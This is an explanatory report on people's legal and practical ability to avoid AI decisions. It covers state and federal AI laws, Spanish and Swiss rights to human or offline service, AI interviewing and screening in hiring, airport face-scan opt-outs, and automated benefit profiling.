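The Trump administration regards this variety of state laws as a burden on AI companies and has spent a year trying to displace them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these efforts. In December 2025 an executive order told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

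None of these is a statute, and EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state law. Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the ban on "algorithmic discrimination" that the commission's proposal singled out as its example. No court has yet ruled on the commission's theory.

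Congress could override state laws, but its proposals have become narrower. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) described a House draft that would have suspended state rules for three years. The following month two of its sponsors, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traced to the earlier draft. The act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but it expressly exempts state rules for companies that use AI. The opt-outs and appeals in California and Colorado apply to those companies, so the bill as introduced would probably leave those rights in place. In November its Democratic sponsor proposed going further and letting any state law stand if it protects people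 more than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, which makes a sweeping override less likely for now.

The federal proposals so far contain no right to refuse AI, and a broad override of state law would leave a Californian tenant with less protection than she has now. Supporters of a single national rule argue that a company serving fifty states should not need fifty procedures for people who object. That would be a good reason to write a federal opt-out.

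### The right to an offline life

On 18 June 2023 voters in Geneva added a right to "digital integrity" to the canton's constitution, with about 94% in favour. Article 21A includes protection from abusive processing of personal data and rights to online security, to be forgotten and to an offline life (*une vie hors ligne*). In November 2024 Neuchâtel, another French-speaking canton, approved a similar right that also mentions life offline, with more than 90% in favour.

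Neither constitution defines an offline life. The Geneva parliament's report on the amendment, *Projet de loi constitutionnelle (12945-B)*, shows that the phrase reached voters without a list of services that must stay available on paper or in person. According to a consultation document from the République et canton de Genève, the canton's data protection commissioner was asked for advice, while the text was still a draft, on how the right might affect public services. A strict reading of the right would oblige every cantonal office to keep a counter open, while a loose one would only stop the canton from punishing people who have no smartphone.

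No court ruling seems to have settled the matter for either right, so their value is still hard to judge. They are clearly limited, though, because constitutional rights in Switzerland mainly bind public authorities, and cantons do not control federal matters such as banking law. A Geneva resident could plausibly invoke Article 21A if the cantonal tax office abolished paper returns, but would have a much weaker argument against a bank that closed its last branch.

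An offline route may still involve AI. A tax office could accept a paper return, scan it and let a program decide whether to audit the taxpayer. The right to an offline route helps people who cannot or will not use digital services, a group that only partly overlaps with people who object to being judged by a program.

Catalonia has dealt more directly with one practical obstacle, compulsory appointments. A 2025 amendment to its law on public administration, published in Spain's official gazette, the BOE (2025), bars offices from ever requiring them. A staffed counter is of little use to someone who avoids the internet if appointments can be booked only online. A rule on appointments is also much easier to enforce than a right to an offline life.

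### The right to reach a person

Spain's customer-service law lets private companies use AI and bots to deal with customers, but a human must attend to customers whenever they ask (Tirant, 2025). The law, *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (BOE, 2025), came into force on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt (KPMG, 2026). It applies to companies with more than 250 employees or a high turnover, and to providers of basic services such as water, energy, post and transport. In finance and telecommunications, older sector rules take priority and the new law only fills the gaps.

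To stop companies from evading this right by making people wait, the law also requires them to answer calls within three minutes on average. According to Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026), an answer counts only if callers can explain why they are calling and ask for personal attention, so a recorded greeting is not enough. Because the limit is an average, a company could still answer most calls at once and leave callers at busy times waiting for twenty minutes.

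European Union law gives consumers a narrower right to a human when they buy financial services at a distance. Since June 2026, a consumer who is dealing with a chatbot or similar tool when buying a loan or an insurance policy online has been able to insist on human intervention before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards. The purpose is to have someone explain the product. The right does not cover the scoring program that decides whether the consumer qualifies.

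Spain's law has a similar gap, because it guarantees customers a conversation with a person but doesn't require a person to decide their case. Suppose an electricity company's program concludes that a customer tampered with his meter and bills him €900. He can skip the chatbot and speak to an employee within minutes. She may be able to correct the bill, or only to read him the program's finding and log a complaint.

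### What each design gives a refuser

These laws, with the European ones, follow three designs, and most of the differences between them concern who has to act and who pays.

| Design | Examples | What a refuser gets | What she may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Colorado's new law, the EU's AI Act | Knowledge that a program takes part | Any other way to apply |
| Objection | California's opt-out, Virginia's profiling opt-out | A decision without the program, if no exception applies | A deadline or quality standard for that decision |
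| Guaranteed route | Spain's customer-service law, Geneva's offline life | A person or an offline channel that must exist | A decision that no program has shaped |

Notice is the cheapest protection for companies to provide, and it reaches the most people because nobody has to ask for it. It can be enough where there is competition, since a tenant who learns that one landlord uses a scoring program can try another. If every landlord in town uses one, she can't avoid it even if she is told about it.

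An objection can get her a different decision, but she has to read the notice, understand it and act in time. Each objection adds to the company's costs, so it has a reason to offer an appeal instead, as in Teresa's case, or to make the human route slow. California's ban on retaliation should stop a landlord from charging objectors a higher rent. It is less clear whether the ban would stop him from taking three weeks over their applications while other tenants move in.

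A guaranteed route depends least on individuals taking action, because the company must staff it whether or not anyone has objected. The main argument against it is the cost of that staffing. A small water company that has to keep people on the phones for a few callers will pass the cost on to all its customers, including those who are happy with the chatbot. But people who never read notices, or who find out about the program only when it goes wrong, can still get help without it.

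## Can a job applicant avoid AI?

A job applicant can sometimes avoid an AI interviewer but can rarely avoid the software that decides whether she gets an interview. Neither European nor American law guarantees her a recruiter who works without such software. Her chances of avoiding AI depend mostly on what the employer offers and whether she can afford to apply elsewhere.

### Where AI enters hiring

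An employer can use AI at every stage of hiring. Advertising software picks who sees a vacancy, and search tools suggest candidates who never applied. Ranking programs compare CVs with the job description, and some seem to rank chatbot-written CVs higher. Other programs mark tests, interview applicants by telephone or score answers that applicants record on their own. Software may then combine the results into a recommendation for the recruiter.

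*When AI Enters the Hiring Funnel* (Liu, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) groups the uses of AI in hiring into three phases: finding candidates, collecting and assessing information about them, and supporting the decision. Across the phases, the researchers found that the same establishments used AI more for non-managerial vacancies than for managerial ones, so applicants for non-managerial jobs are more likely to encounter it.

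Estimates of how many employers use AI in hiring vary with what researchers count. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that more than half of US firms and 94% to 98% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, use it. A 2025 survey by the Society for Human Resource Management, a professional body, found that only 43% of organisations used AI for any personnel work, and about half of those used it in recruiting. The most common recruiting task was writing job descriptions, which applicants have no reason to refuse. Applicants to very large American companies can probably assume that software will process their applications, but a small firm may well still have someone who reads every CV.

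Applicants tend to learn about AI late, and mainly about the parts they can see or hear. Nobody tells a woman when an advertising system hasn't shown her a vacancy. If she applies for a job, any ranking happens out of her sight, and most American employers have no duty to mention it. She will usually notice a voice agent. If she records her answers on a website, she knows that no interviewer is present but may not know whether a person or a program will score them.

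Employers also have a reason not to tell jobseekers that they use AI. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes an experiment with 4,562 jobseekers. Those told that AI would match them with employers were about a quarter less likely to take part than those told that humans would. Jobseekers told nothing about the method were as willing to take part as those told that humans would do the matching, so people may well assume a human is involved when nobody mentions AI. Disclosure helps people who want to refuse AI, but it leaves employers with fewer applicants.

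### An AI interviewer in the Philippines

The best evidence on what applicants do when they can choose a human comes from call-centre recruitment in the Philippines. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff for large American and European firms. Between March and June 2025, the company received 70,884 applications for entry-level jobs paying about $280 to $435 a month.

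A computer randomly divided the 67,056 eligible applications into three groups. It assigned 40,103 to an AI voice agent called Anna and 13,557 to a human recruiter. The remaining 13,396 applicants could choose between the two.

Anna, the AI interviewer, used the same interview guide as the recruiters. It began each call by telling the applicant that it was an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision. Applicants who completed the interview took a half-hour test of English and reasoning. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to offer the applicant a job.

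Applicants did slightly better with Anna:

| Share of all applicants in the group | Assigned to Anna | Assigned to a recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 9.73% | 8.70% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% |

The first difference is about one extra offer per hundred applicants, or 12% more offers. Of the recruiters surveyed, 61% had expected Anna's interviews to be worse. The transcripts suggest why they were wrong. Half of Anna's interviews covered at least ten of the 14 topics in the guide, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews, so whoever made the decision had more information. The revised *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) adds that the people hired through Anna were no less productive.

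An applicant who preferred a human interviewer would not have waited longer for an answer. Among applicants who were interviewed remotely and eventually hired, those assigned to Anna typically had their interview within about a third of a day, and those assigned to a recruiter within half a day. But recruiters took a median of 6.7 days to decide after Anna's interviews and 2.6 days after their own, because they had to review conversations they had not held.

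### Who chose the AI interviewer

Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% picked Anna. The share was 82% among remote applicants and 69% among those who came to a recruitment centre. Convenience probably explains much of this, because Anna could interview applicants at any hour, including straight after the invitation.

The procedure may also have biased applicants' choice of interviewer. If they did not answer the invitation in time, Anna, the AI voice agent, rang them, explained the process and asked which interviewer they wanted. The company did this because most applicants had dealt with human recruiters but never a voice agent. For applicants who disliked AI, the call meant talking to an AI to ask for a human interviewer.

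Even applicants who expected AI to affect them badly at work often chose Anna for the fifteen-minute call. In a survey, 65% of this group had chosen Anna, compared with 77% of those who expected AI to affect them well. Only 14% of invited applicants completed the survey.

Some applicants had a good reason to avoid the human interviewer. Reports of gender discrimination were about half as common after interviews with Anna as after interviews with a human (3.3% against 6.0%), although few people made them. According to NPR's *Recruiting companies are starting to hold job interviews using AI*, women were also more likely than men to choose Anna. A human alternative protects applicants who distrust software, but those who expect a recruiter to be prejudiced may prefer the software.

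Applicants assigned to Anna had no such choice. In 5% of the transcribed interviews with Anna, the applicant said they did not want to talk to an AI and the interview ended. In another 7%, the system failed. Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*, a summary from Jabarian's university, puts these figures at 3.2% and 8%. These applicants were presumably no longer considered for the job, because only people who completed an interview went on to the test.

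5% of applicants refused during a call, but 22% chose a recruiter when they could. Most people who would rather talk to a human seem to accept an AI interviewer when refusing might lose them the job. An employer that counts only the applicants who hang up will therefore underestimate how many want an alternative.

Applicants who chose the recruiter had still been screened by software. Before inviting remote applicants to an interview, the company calculated an "engagement score" from how much detail they had given and rejected those who scored too low, so only those who passed could choose their interviewer.

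### What the Philippine results leave open

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, points out that the experiment covers one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. Call centres are unusual because staff leave so often that recruiters are always hiring. PSG's recruiters made an offer to anyone above a certain standard, so better interviews could lead to more offers. When fifty people apply for one post as a museum curator, only one can get it, so AI interviews might change who is hired but could not improve the applicants' chances as a group.

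Applicants for other jobs may also care more about who interviews them. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that voice AI probably suits high-volume, structured roles best for now. A senior nurse who wants to know how a ward treats its staff loses more by talking to software than someone applying to five call centres in a week. According to NPR, PSG nevertheless plans to use Anna in 80 countries and for many kinds of work.

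The employer's costs also differ between countries. Jabarian and Henkel roughly estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 in a low-wage market and $6.37 in a high-wage one, while an AI interview costs between $1.30 and $3.03. Employers in high-wage countries therefore have more reason to withdraw the human option, though keeping it would still be affordable. If 22% of 10,000 applicants in such a country chose a recruiter, their interviews would cost about $11,000 more than AI interviews at the lowest AI price.

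PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid post as the company's chief AI economist, so similar experiments by researchers without such ties would be useful.

### What an employer can infer from the choice

The applicants who chose Anna had slightly lower test scores than those who chose a recruiter, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in English against 3.37, and 47.5 out of 100 in reasoning against 49.8. An employer that notices such a pattern could judge people by their choice of interviewer as well as by their answers. This adverse inference can harm people who accept AI as well as those who refuse it.

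Suppose, for example, that an employer lets 200 applicants, 100 strong and 100 weak, choose between an AI and a human interviewer. If 60 of the strong applicants and 90 of the weak ones choose the AI, an applicant in the AI group has a 40% chance of being strong (60 of 150), compared with 80% in the human group (40 of 50). Before anyone chose, every applicant had a 50% chance of being strong.

The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of new evidence:

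P(strong | chose AI) = (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

P(strong | chose human) = (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.8

In this case, declining AI helps an applicant, while a strong applicant who chose it because she was free at midnight is at a disadvantage. The pattern could also be reversed. If 90 of the 100 strong applicants and 60 of the 100 weak ones chose the AI, only 10 of the 50 people who asked for a human would be strong, and the employer's estimate that any one of them is strong would fall to 20%. A recruiter who wrongly believed in this second pattern would penalise refusers just as much as one who had measured it.

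*Choice as Signal*, by Jabarian and the economist Pëllumb Reshidi, uses the Philippine data to model what happens when employers make such inferences. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises three scenarios.

If the employer ignores which interviewer applicants choose, applicants gain and the firm loses. Applicants pick the interviewer they expect to look better with, and the firm hires more of them, including more who turn out to be poor matches.

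If an employer considers applicants' choice of interviewer when deciding whom to hire, and applicants do not know this, the firm hires more accurately. Strong applicants gain, and weak ones do worse than they would if the firm assigned interviewers at random.

If both sides know that the choice matters, some weak applicants switch to asking for a human. In the invented example, if only 60 weak applicants still chose the AI, the firm would learn nothing from the choice. Fewer weak applicants switch in the model, presumably because those who ask for a human then have to impress one. The firm and the strong applicants still gain slightly, and the weak applicants remain worse off than under random assignment.

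Chicago Booth concludes that regulators may need to limit how firms use such information, or require them to assign interviewers arbitrarily. This would protect weak applicants from the inference, but it would also remove everyone's chance to decline AI. Combining human and AI screening gave the highest overall benefit in the model's simulations, but it also excludes applicants who want no AI at all.

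The differences in the real test scores are much smaller than the invented ones, so a sensible employer would learn little from an applicant's choice. An employer could also hide the choice from whoever makes the hiring decision. PSG's recruiters knew which remote applicants had talked to Anna, but not which of them had chosen to, because most had been assigned to Anna at random. At the recruitment centres, the recruiters asked applicants to choose, so they knew what each applicant had chosen. An ordinary employer that lets everyone choose would have to remove the interviewer's identity from the transcript and give the transcript to a colleague who had not held the interview.

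### Recorded interviews and the people who leave

Many applicants instead face an asynchronous interview, in which they record answers to set questions on a website without an interviewer. Avery and colleagues tested this format on 3,296 people who applied for real jobs in the United States as programmers, web designers or content creators. They randomly assigned most applicants to recorded audio or video interviews, a few to live online interviews, and the rest to a control group with no interview at this stage.

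Roughly 85 of every 100 applicants in the control group continued their applications. Live interviews cut that share by 20%, to about 68, and recorded interviews cut it by 53%, to about 40. The live group had only 94 people, so its figure is less certain. Recorded interviews also put off some of the best-qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete them.

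AI alone cannot explain the losses, because the study assigned humans to assess about half of the recorded interviews. A separate experiment with more than 600 people interested in such jobs pointed to two other reasons. Participants believed that employers invite more candidates to recorded interviews, so they expected more competition, and they also thought the process was less fair.

Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the completed interviews. The tool scored women and applicants from under-represented racial minorities higher than the recruiters did, and the share of women on a shortlist based on its scores was over ten percentage points higher. Women were therefore more likely to abandon a process in which AI scoring would have helped them.

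The tool's scores were also generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants had found a job a year later, and how senior it was. Recruiters gave too much weight to the first answer, and their scores varied with the time of day. This is a serious argument for AI assessment, although finding a job, even a senior one, does not show that an applicant would have done well in the one advertised.

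Drop-out rates vary so much between studies that no single figure measures objection to AI. In one of the experiments in *Better Together* (2025), 4,323 applicants for four real jobs received an invitation to a live AI interview that took 30 to 40 minutes, and 1,108 completed it. Many of the other three-quarters may have lacked the time rather than objected to AI.

The study also notes that completing the interview may signal a stronger preference for the job. A recruiter could reasonably take a missing interview as a lack of interest, even if the applicant skipped it on principle. She can reduce this risk by writing to explain her refusal, if she can find a contact at the employer.

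Some jobseekers told Fortune (2025) that AI interviewers made them feel unappreciated and that they would rather miss an opportunity than work for managers who would not make time to meet them. Human resources specialists said the software saves those managers time in first-round calls. Applicants with other offers can refuse an AI interview, but someone whose unemployment benefit ends next month probably has to accept it.

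### The right to ask in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool and explain in the notice how to request an alternative selection process.

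The city's rules do not require the employer to grant the request for an alternative. A candidate with a disability may be entitled to an adjustment under other laws, so an applicant with a stammer could have a strong case for avoiding a program that scores speech. Someone who simply objects to the program can ask to avoid it, but has no further remedy if the employer refuses.

The law also leaves employers to decide whether it covers them. It applies to a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override a human conclusion. A company whose recruiters consider a tool's ranking alongside other factors can conclude that the law does not apply and publish nothing.

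For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting the rest, since an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a notice is breaking the law, uses no such tool or has decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. In each case, the jobseeker has no notice to respond to.

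The New York state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. When the auditors called the city's helpline with test questions about the law, 75% of their calls went to the wrong place. The city had relied largely on complaints from applicants, most of whom could not have known they had grounds to complain.

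### Consent in Illinois

Illinois has a stronger rule for a narrower practice. Since 2020, employers that ask applicants to record video interviews have not been allowed to use AI to analyse the recordings unless they first tell applicants, explain in general terms how the AI works and get their consent.

This is an opt-in, so the analysis cannot start unless the applicant agrees. But the act does not require employers to offer another form of assessment to Illinois applicants who refuse, and, unlike the GDPR's rule on consent, it does not clearly prevent employers from rejecting them.

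The act also covers only video. It does not apply to a program that ranks her CV, and a voice agent that interviews her by telephone falls outside it. Since January 2026 a separate amendment to the state's human rights law has required employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment or hiring, and has prohibited uses that discriminate. It contains no right to opt out. (The hiring exception to California's opt-out can leave jobseekers there in the same position.)

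### One supplier, many employers

An applicant who objects to one company's software can apply to another, but both may use the same supplier. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

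Workday argued that its customers made the hiring decisions and that it was not an employer. In July 2024 the judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 or over to join the age discrimination claim as a group. Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned.

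Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. That was still an allegation in February 2026, when CXR discussed the case in *When AI Becomes a Labor Market Actor*, an article for recruiters. CXR expects employers to keep adopting AI anyway, because finance directors respond to lower hiring costs and better retention.

A victory for Mobley could make suppliers test their products more carefully and pay people whom the software had wrongly excluded. It would not entitle the next applicant to have a person read her CV first. She could avoid Workday by applying elsewhere only if she knew which employers use it.

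## Can people deal with government without AI?

A jobseeker who dislikes one employer's software can try another employer, but a benefits claimant cannot take her case to another agency, so whether she can avoid AI depends on what the agency offers. Travellers at American airports have a fairly good alternative, since they can decline a face scan, show their documents to an officer and still catch their flights. Benefits claimants have usually had no such option, even when an official formally decided their case.

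### Face scans at the airport

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, uses cameras to check many travellers' identities. The traveller presents a passport or driving licence, a camera photographs her, and a program compares the photograph with the one on the document. If they match, an officer sends her on to the security scanners.

Under TSA's policy in *Facial Recognition Technology*, travellers can decline the photograph and have an officer check their document by eye, without losing their place in the queue, waiting longer than others or facing a penalty. According to TSA's *How do passengers know they are not required to participate?*, travellers learn of this right from signs, screens and officers. If all of this happened every time, declining would meet the four conditions of a realistic refusal.

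In May 2025 staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, published a report on the scans. The board had too few members to act because President Trump had dismissed three in January. Its staff recommended that TSA keep the scans voluntary and explain them better. They also found that errors were rare. The newest matching program failed to recognise about 0.21% of West African travellers, the highest rate for any group and only 9% above the average.

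People who check faces by eye make mistakes too. In a 2014 experiment, Australian passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed somebody else. Privacy is therefore a stronger reason than accuracy for a traveller to decline the scan. Cope and Ladun (2026), in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial Recognition Data*, report that government auditors found a "significant weakness" in how the technology protects passengers' data, though the details are classified.

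The best evidence on what happens to people who decline comes from the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against harmful uses of AI and wants TSA to halt its airport face scans. In *Comply to Fly?*, Buolamwini, Raman and Dean (2025) analysed 420 responses to the League's survey about trips through 91 airports between March 2024 and June 2025. In 99% of responses, travellers said no officer had mentioned the right to opt out, and in more than half they said they had seen no sign about it.

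| What respondents did | What happened or why | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to opt out (237) | Succeeded | 195 |
| | Failed | 29 |
| | Were unsure whether it had worked | 13 |
| Did not ask (174) | Did not know they could | 83 |
| | Had their faces scanned before they could ask | 48 |
| | Felt uncomfortable or feared the consequences | 35 |
| | Gave no such reason | 8 |

More than four in five of those who asked to opt out succeeded. However, 27 respondents said officers had set them aside for extra manual checks, and one of them missed a flight partly as a result. Another 23 said officers had told them something false, for example that the scans were mandatory or that people who refused would go on a list.

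What happened when travellers declined the photo depended a lot on the officer. At Las Vegas airport in March 2025, one officer closed her lane, took about ten minutes over a traveller's documents and suggested "just allowing the photo next time". Another officer there that month told a traveller who declined that this was fine, checked the licence and let the traveller through.

### What the survey can show

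The respondents selected themselves. The League publicised its survey on social media and through newsletters, while also telling travellers that they could refuse. People who had been through an unpleasant checkpoint had more reason to respond than people who had barely noticed the camera, so the survey probably overstates how often officers are rude. It probably also understates how many travellers don't know about the opt-out, since many respondents had heard of it from the League.

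This kind of bias matters less for the finding about officers, because they could not have known which travellers would later answer a survey. Some travellers whom officers did inform may not have responded because they had nothing to complain about. But the figure is 1%, so a great many of them would have to be missing from the survey for informing travellers to be normal practice.

In the survey, 74% of respondents received no clear information about the programme, but only 95 of the 420 (23%) mentioned not knowing that they could refuse. The 74% figure has circulated misleadingly as the share who did not know they could opt out. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the League, used it that way, according to Marketplace's *Travelers aren't big fans of TSA's facial recognition program, report finds* (2025).

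TSA seems to publish no count of refusals. The closest official figures come from Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which also lets US citizens decline face scans. *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure From the United States* (2025), published in the Federal Register, gives refusal rates of about 0.28% for citizens boarding flights abroad, 0.13% for those arriving by air and 0.21% for those crossing a land border on foot. An older figure of 0.18% came from 13,000 travellers at one airport over two days in 2019, so it is based on roughly 23 refusals.

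The League's survey respondents were unusual. About 57% of them asked to opt out, some 200 times the rate among citizens leaving the country, and the differences between the checkpoints are far too small to explain that gap. CBP's figures also don't show that the other 99.7% were content, because some of them may not have known they could opt out.

Complaints are an equally poor guide, because TSA's complaint system had no category for facial recognition and the board's staff thought travellers lacked a proper way to report their concerns. TSA identified 97 complaints about face scans between May 2023 and February 2024, when it was receiving about 2,000 reports a day on all subjects.

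### An opt-out that depends on the agency

Miller wrote in *You don't have to let TSA scan your face* (November 2026) that travellers could still refuse, "almost certainly without any major repercussions". But the opt-out is only TSA's policy, and the agency has not always described it as permanent. SecurityInfoWatch's *TSA to expand its facial recognition program to over 400 airports* quotes David Pekoske, then TSA's head, predicting that the agency would "eventually" require biometrics (identification by physical features) "across the board", which he considered more effective and efficient.

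A separate directive from the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, had let citizens refuse face recognition for purposes other than law enforcement. It disappeared from the department's website in February 2025. According to Buolamwini and colleagues, the department did not tell the oversight board whether the directive still applied.

New equipment could also make refusal harder, even if policy doesn't change. Liang (2026), in *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel*, reports that TSA is adding gates that check passengers' faces automatically. A traveller who declines a face scan at a staffed desk already has an officer in front of her, but at an automatic gate she needs TSA to keep a staffed lane open nearby. If only one officer works in that lane, she could wait much longer.

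A Senate bill would make TSA's face scans opt-in instead of opt-out. According to The Lobby News' *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025* (2025), TSA would have to notify passengers before each scan and obtain their "affirmative express consent". Travellers who missed the sign, or were too nervous to ask, would get the manual check by default. The 2023 version went further, and Papers, Please!'s *Senate postpones hearing on TSA facial recognition and ID verification* (2025) criticises the newer one for giving TSA explicit authority to verify passengers' identities.

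Senators from both parties sponsor the bill, and EPIC (2025) and the American Civil Liberties Union backed it. Airlines, airports and travel companies urged lawmakers to oppose it, according to Biometric Update's *Airlines push back against Senate effort to limit TSA facial recognition*. The Senate Commerce Committee postponed its session on the bill in July 2025. The bill was still in committee in September 2026 (LegiScan, *Traveler Privacy Protection Act of 2025*, 2025), and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. A broader bill would require federal biometric systems to have explicit authorisation from Congress, according to Kimery's *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (2026).

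Foreign visitors have less choice at the border. The rule CBP published in October 2025 allows it to photograph all non-citizens entering or leaving the United States, including children and people over 79, whom it previously exempted. Only citizens can decline. A British tourist can refuse to be photographed by TSA before a domestic flight from Boston to Chicago, but not by CBP when flying home.

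### When an official confirms the computer's answer

A traveller who declines a face scan only needs an officer to look at her passport. Judging a benefits claimant's circumstances takes longer, which gives the official more reason to rely on a program.

In 2014 Poland began using a computer program to sort unemployed people into three categories. The program gave points for 24 items, such as age, disability and reasons for looking for work, and the total determined what help each person could get. People in the second category could apply for most training and job schemes. About a third of claimants were put in the third category and were ineligible for nearly all of these schemes. Someone who refused the assessment could lose their registration as unemployed, and often their public health insurance.

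The program's result was officially a suggestion that a clerk could change. Clerks changed it in 0.58% of cases, according to government figures that Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, published in 2015. Panoptykon found that clerks had little time, worried about how their managers would react and tended to assume that the computer was objective.

The program had only 24 items to work with, so it seems unlikely that experienced clerks would have agreed with it 169 times out of 170 if they had judged each case for themselves. The low rate of changes does not prove that they were rubber-stamping its results, though. Clerks would seldom need to change the results of a very accurate program, and a clerk who disagreed could also influence the total by recording an answer differently.

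Suppose Marta, a 54-year-old seamstress, wants to retrain as a carer, and the program puts her in the third category. She tells the clerk that she nursed her mother for six years, which none of the questions covered. The clerk believes her and has the power to move her up. But he would have to justify the change, several people are waiting outside, and nobody will ask him to justify leaving the category alone. So he leaves it, and Marta gets the program's decision even though she spoke to a person who could have changed it.

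Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament, not a minister, had to define what data the state could collect for it. Clerks' deference to the profiling was not the reason. Under the GDPR, a government running such a program today could argue that the decisions were not solely automated because a clerk was involved.

Human involvement can still reduce mistakes. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to find fraudulent benefit claims, and demanded repayment plus penalties of up to four times the amount. When the agency later reviewed its cases, it found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the program had made alone were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part.

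These groups of cases were not identical, so staff involvement may not explain the whole difference. If it does, officials prevented about half of the mistakes and approved the rest, so their involvement helped but was a poor safeguard for an innocent claimant. In 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit over the false accusations.

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about suspected child neglect and decide which ones to investigate, with the help of a program that scores the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault caused the program to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overriding some scores required a supervisor's approval.

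The staff in Allegheny County had their own information because they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. A clerk who sees little except the program's questions and its answer has less basis for disagreeing with it. For someone who wants to avoid AI, it therefore matters more whether the official examines the case before seeing the program's result than whether the official signs the decision.

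### Getting a person on the phone

People often need to ask an agency a question before it makes a decision, and an AI program may answer their call first. In 2025 the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, put an AI agent on its national telephone line. The agency said the agent was soon handling around 40% of calls. KFF Health News reported that former officials had tested an earlier version under President Biden and shelved it because it performed badly.

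Callers could still ask for a human, and by the agency's measure the average wait fell from about 30 minutes in January 2025 to about seven in September. But the agency counted everyone who accepted a callback as having waited no time at all, although some waited hours for the call. When the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat and a critic of the agency's leadership, made 50 test calls in June 2025, more than half ended without an answer from a person, and the average wait was about 102 minutes.

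Fifty calls are a small sample, and the agency added staff to its phone lines during the summer, so both sets of figures may be roughly right for their dates. An AI agent can also help people who refuse to talk to it, because the queue for a human gets shorter if the agent handles simple questions such as when a payment is due. That benefit disappears if the agency cuts phone staff in response, and the Social Security Administration was reducing its total workforce by about 7,000 that year.

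The agency also tried to limit the ways people can deal with it without the internet. In March 2025 it announced that people claiming many benefits could no longer prove their identity by telephone and would have to use an online account or visit an office. Its staff estimated that this would bring in at least 75,000 extra visitors a week. After protests from groups representing older and disabled people, it dropped the requirement for benefit claims in April. Later that year, Nextgov reported that the agency aimed to halve office visits in the 2026 financial year, from more than 31 million.

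Online-only services and AI systems that handle enquiries are different obstacles, but both push the same people to visit an office or phone instead. Each time an office or phone line closes, the remaining ways to reach a person become more crowded.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reported that it answered 88% of calls to its main lines in the 2024 filing season. The National Taxpayer Advocate, an official who represents taxpayers inside the agency, pointed out that IRS employees had answered only about a third of all calls. The 88% figure left out callers who went to automated services or hung up before joining a queue.

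In Britain, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in January 2025 that the tax authority, HMRC, had cut off nearly 44,000 callers in 2023–24 after they had waited for 70 minutes. The committee suspected HMRC of letting its phone service decline to push people online, which HMRC denied. HMRC plans to handle 90% of its dealings with the public through digital self-service by 2029–30, up from about three-quarters in 2025.

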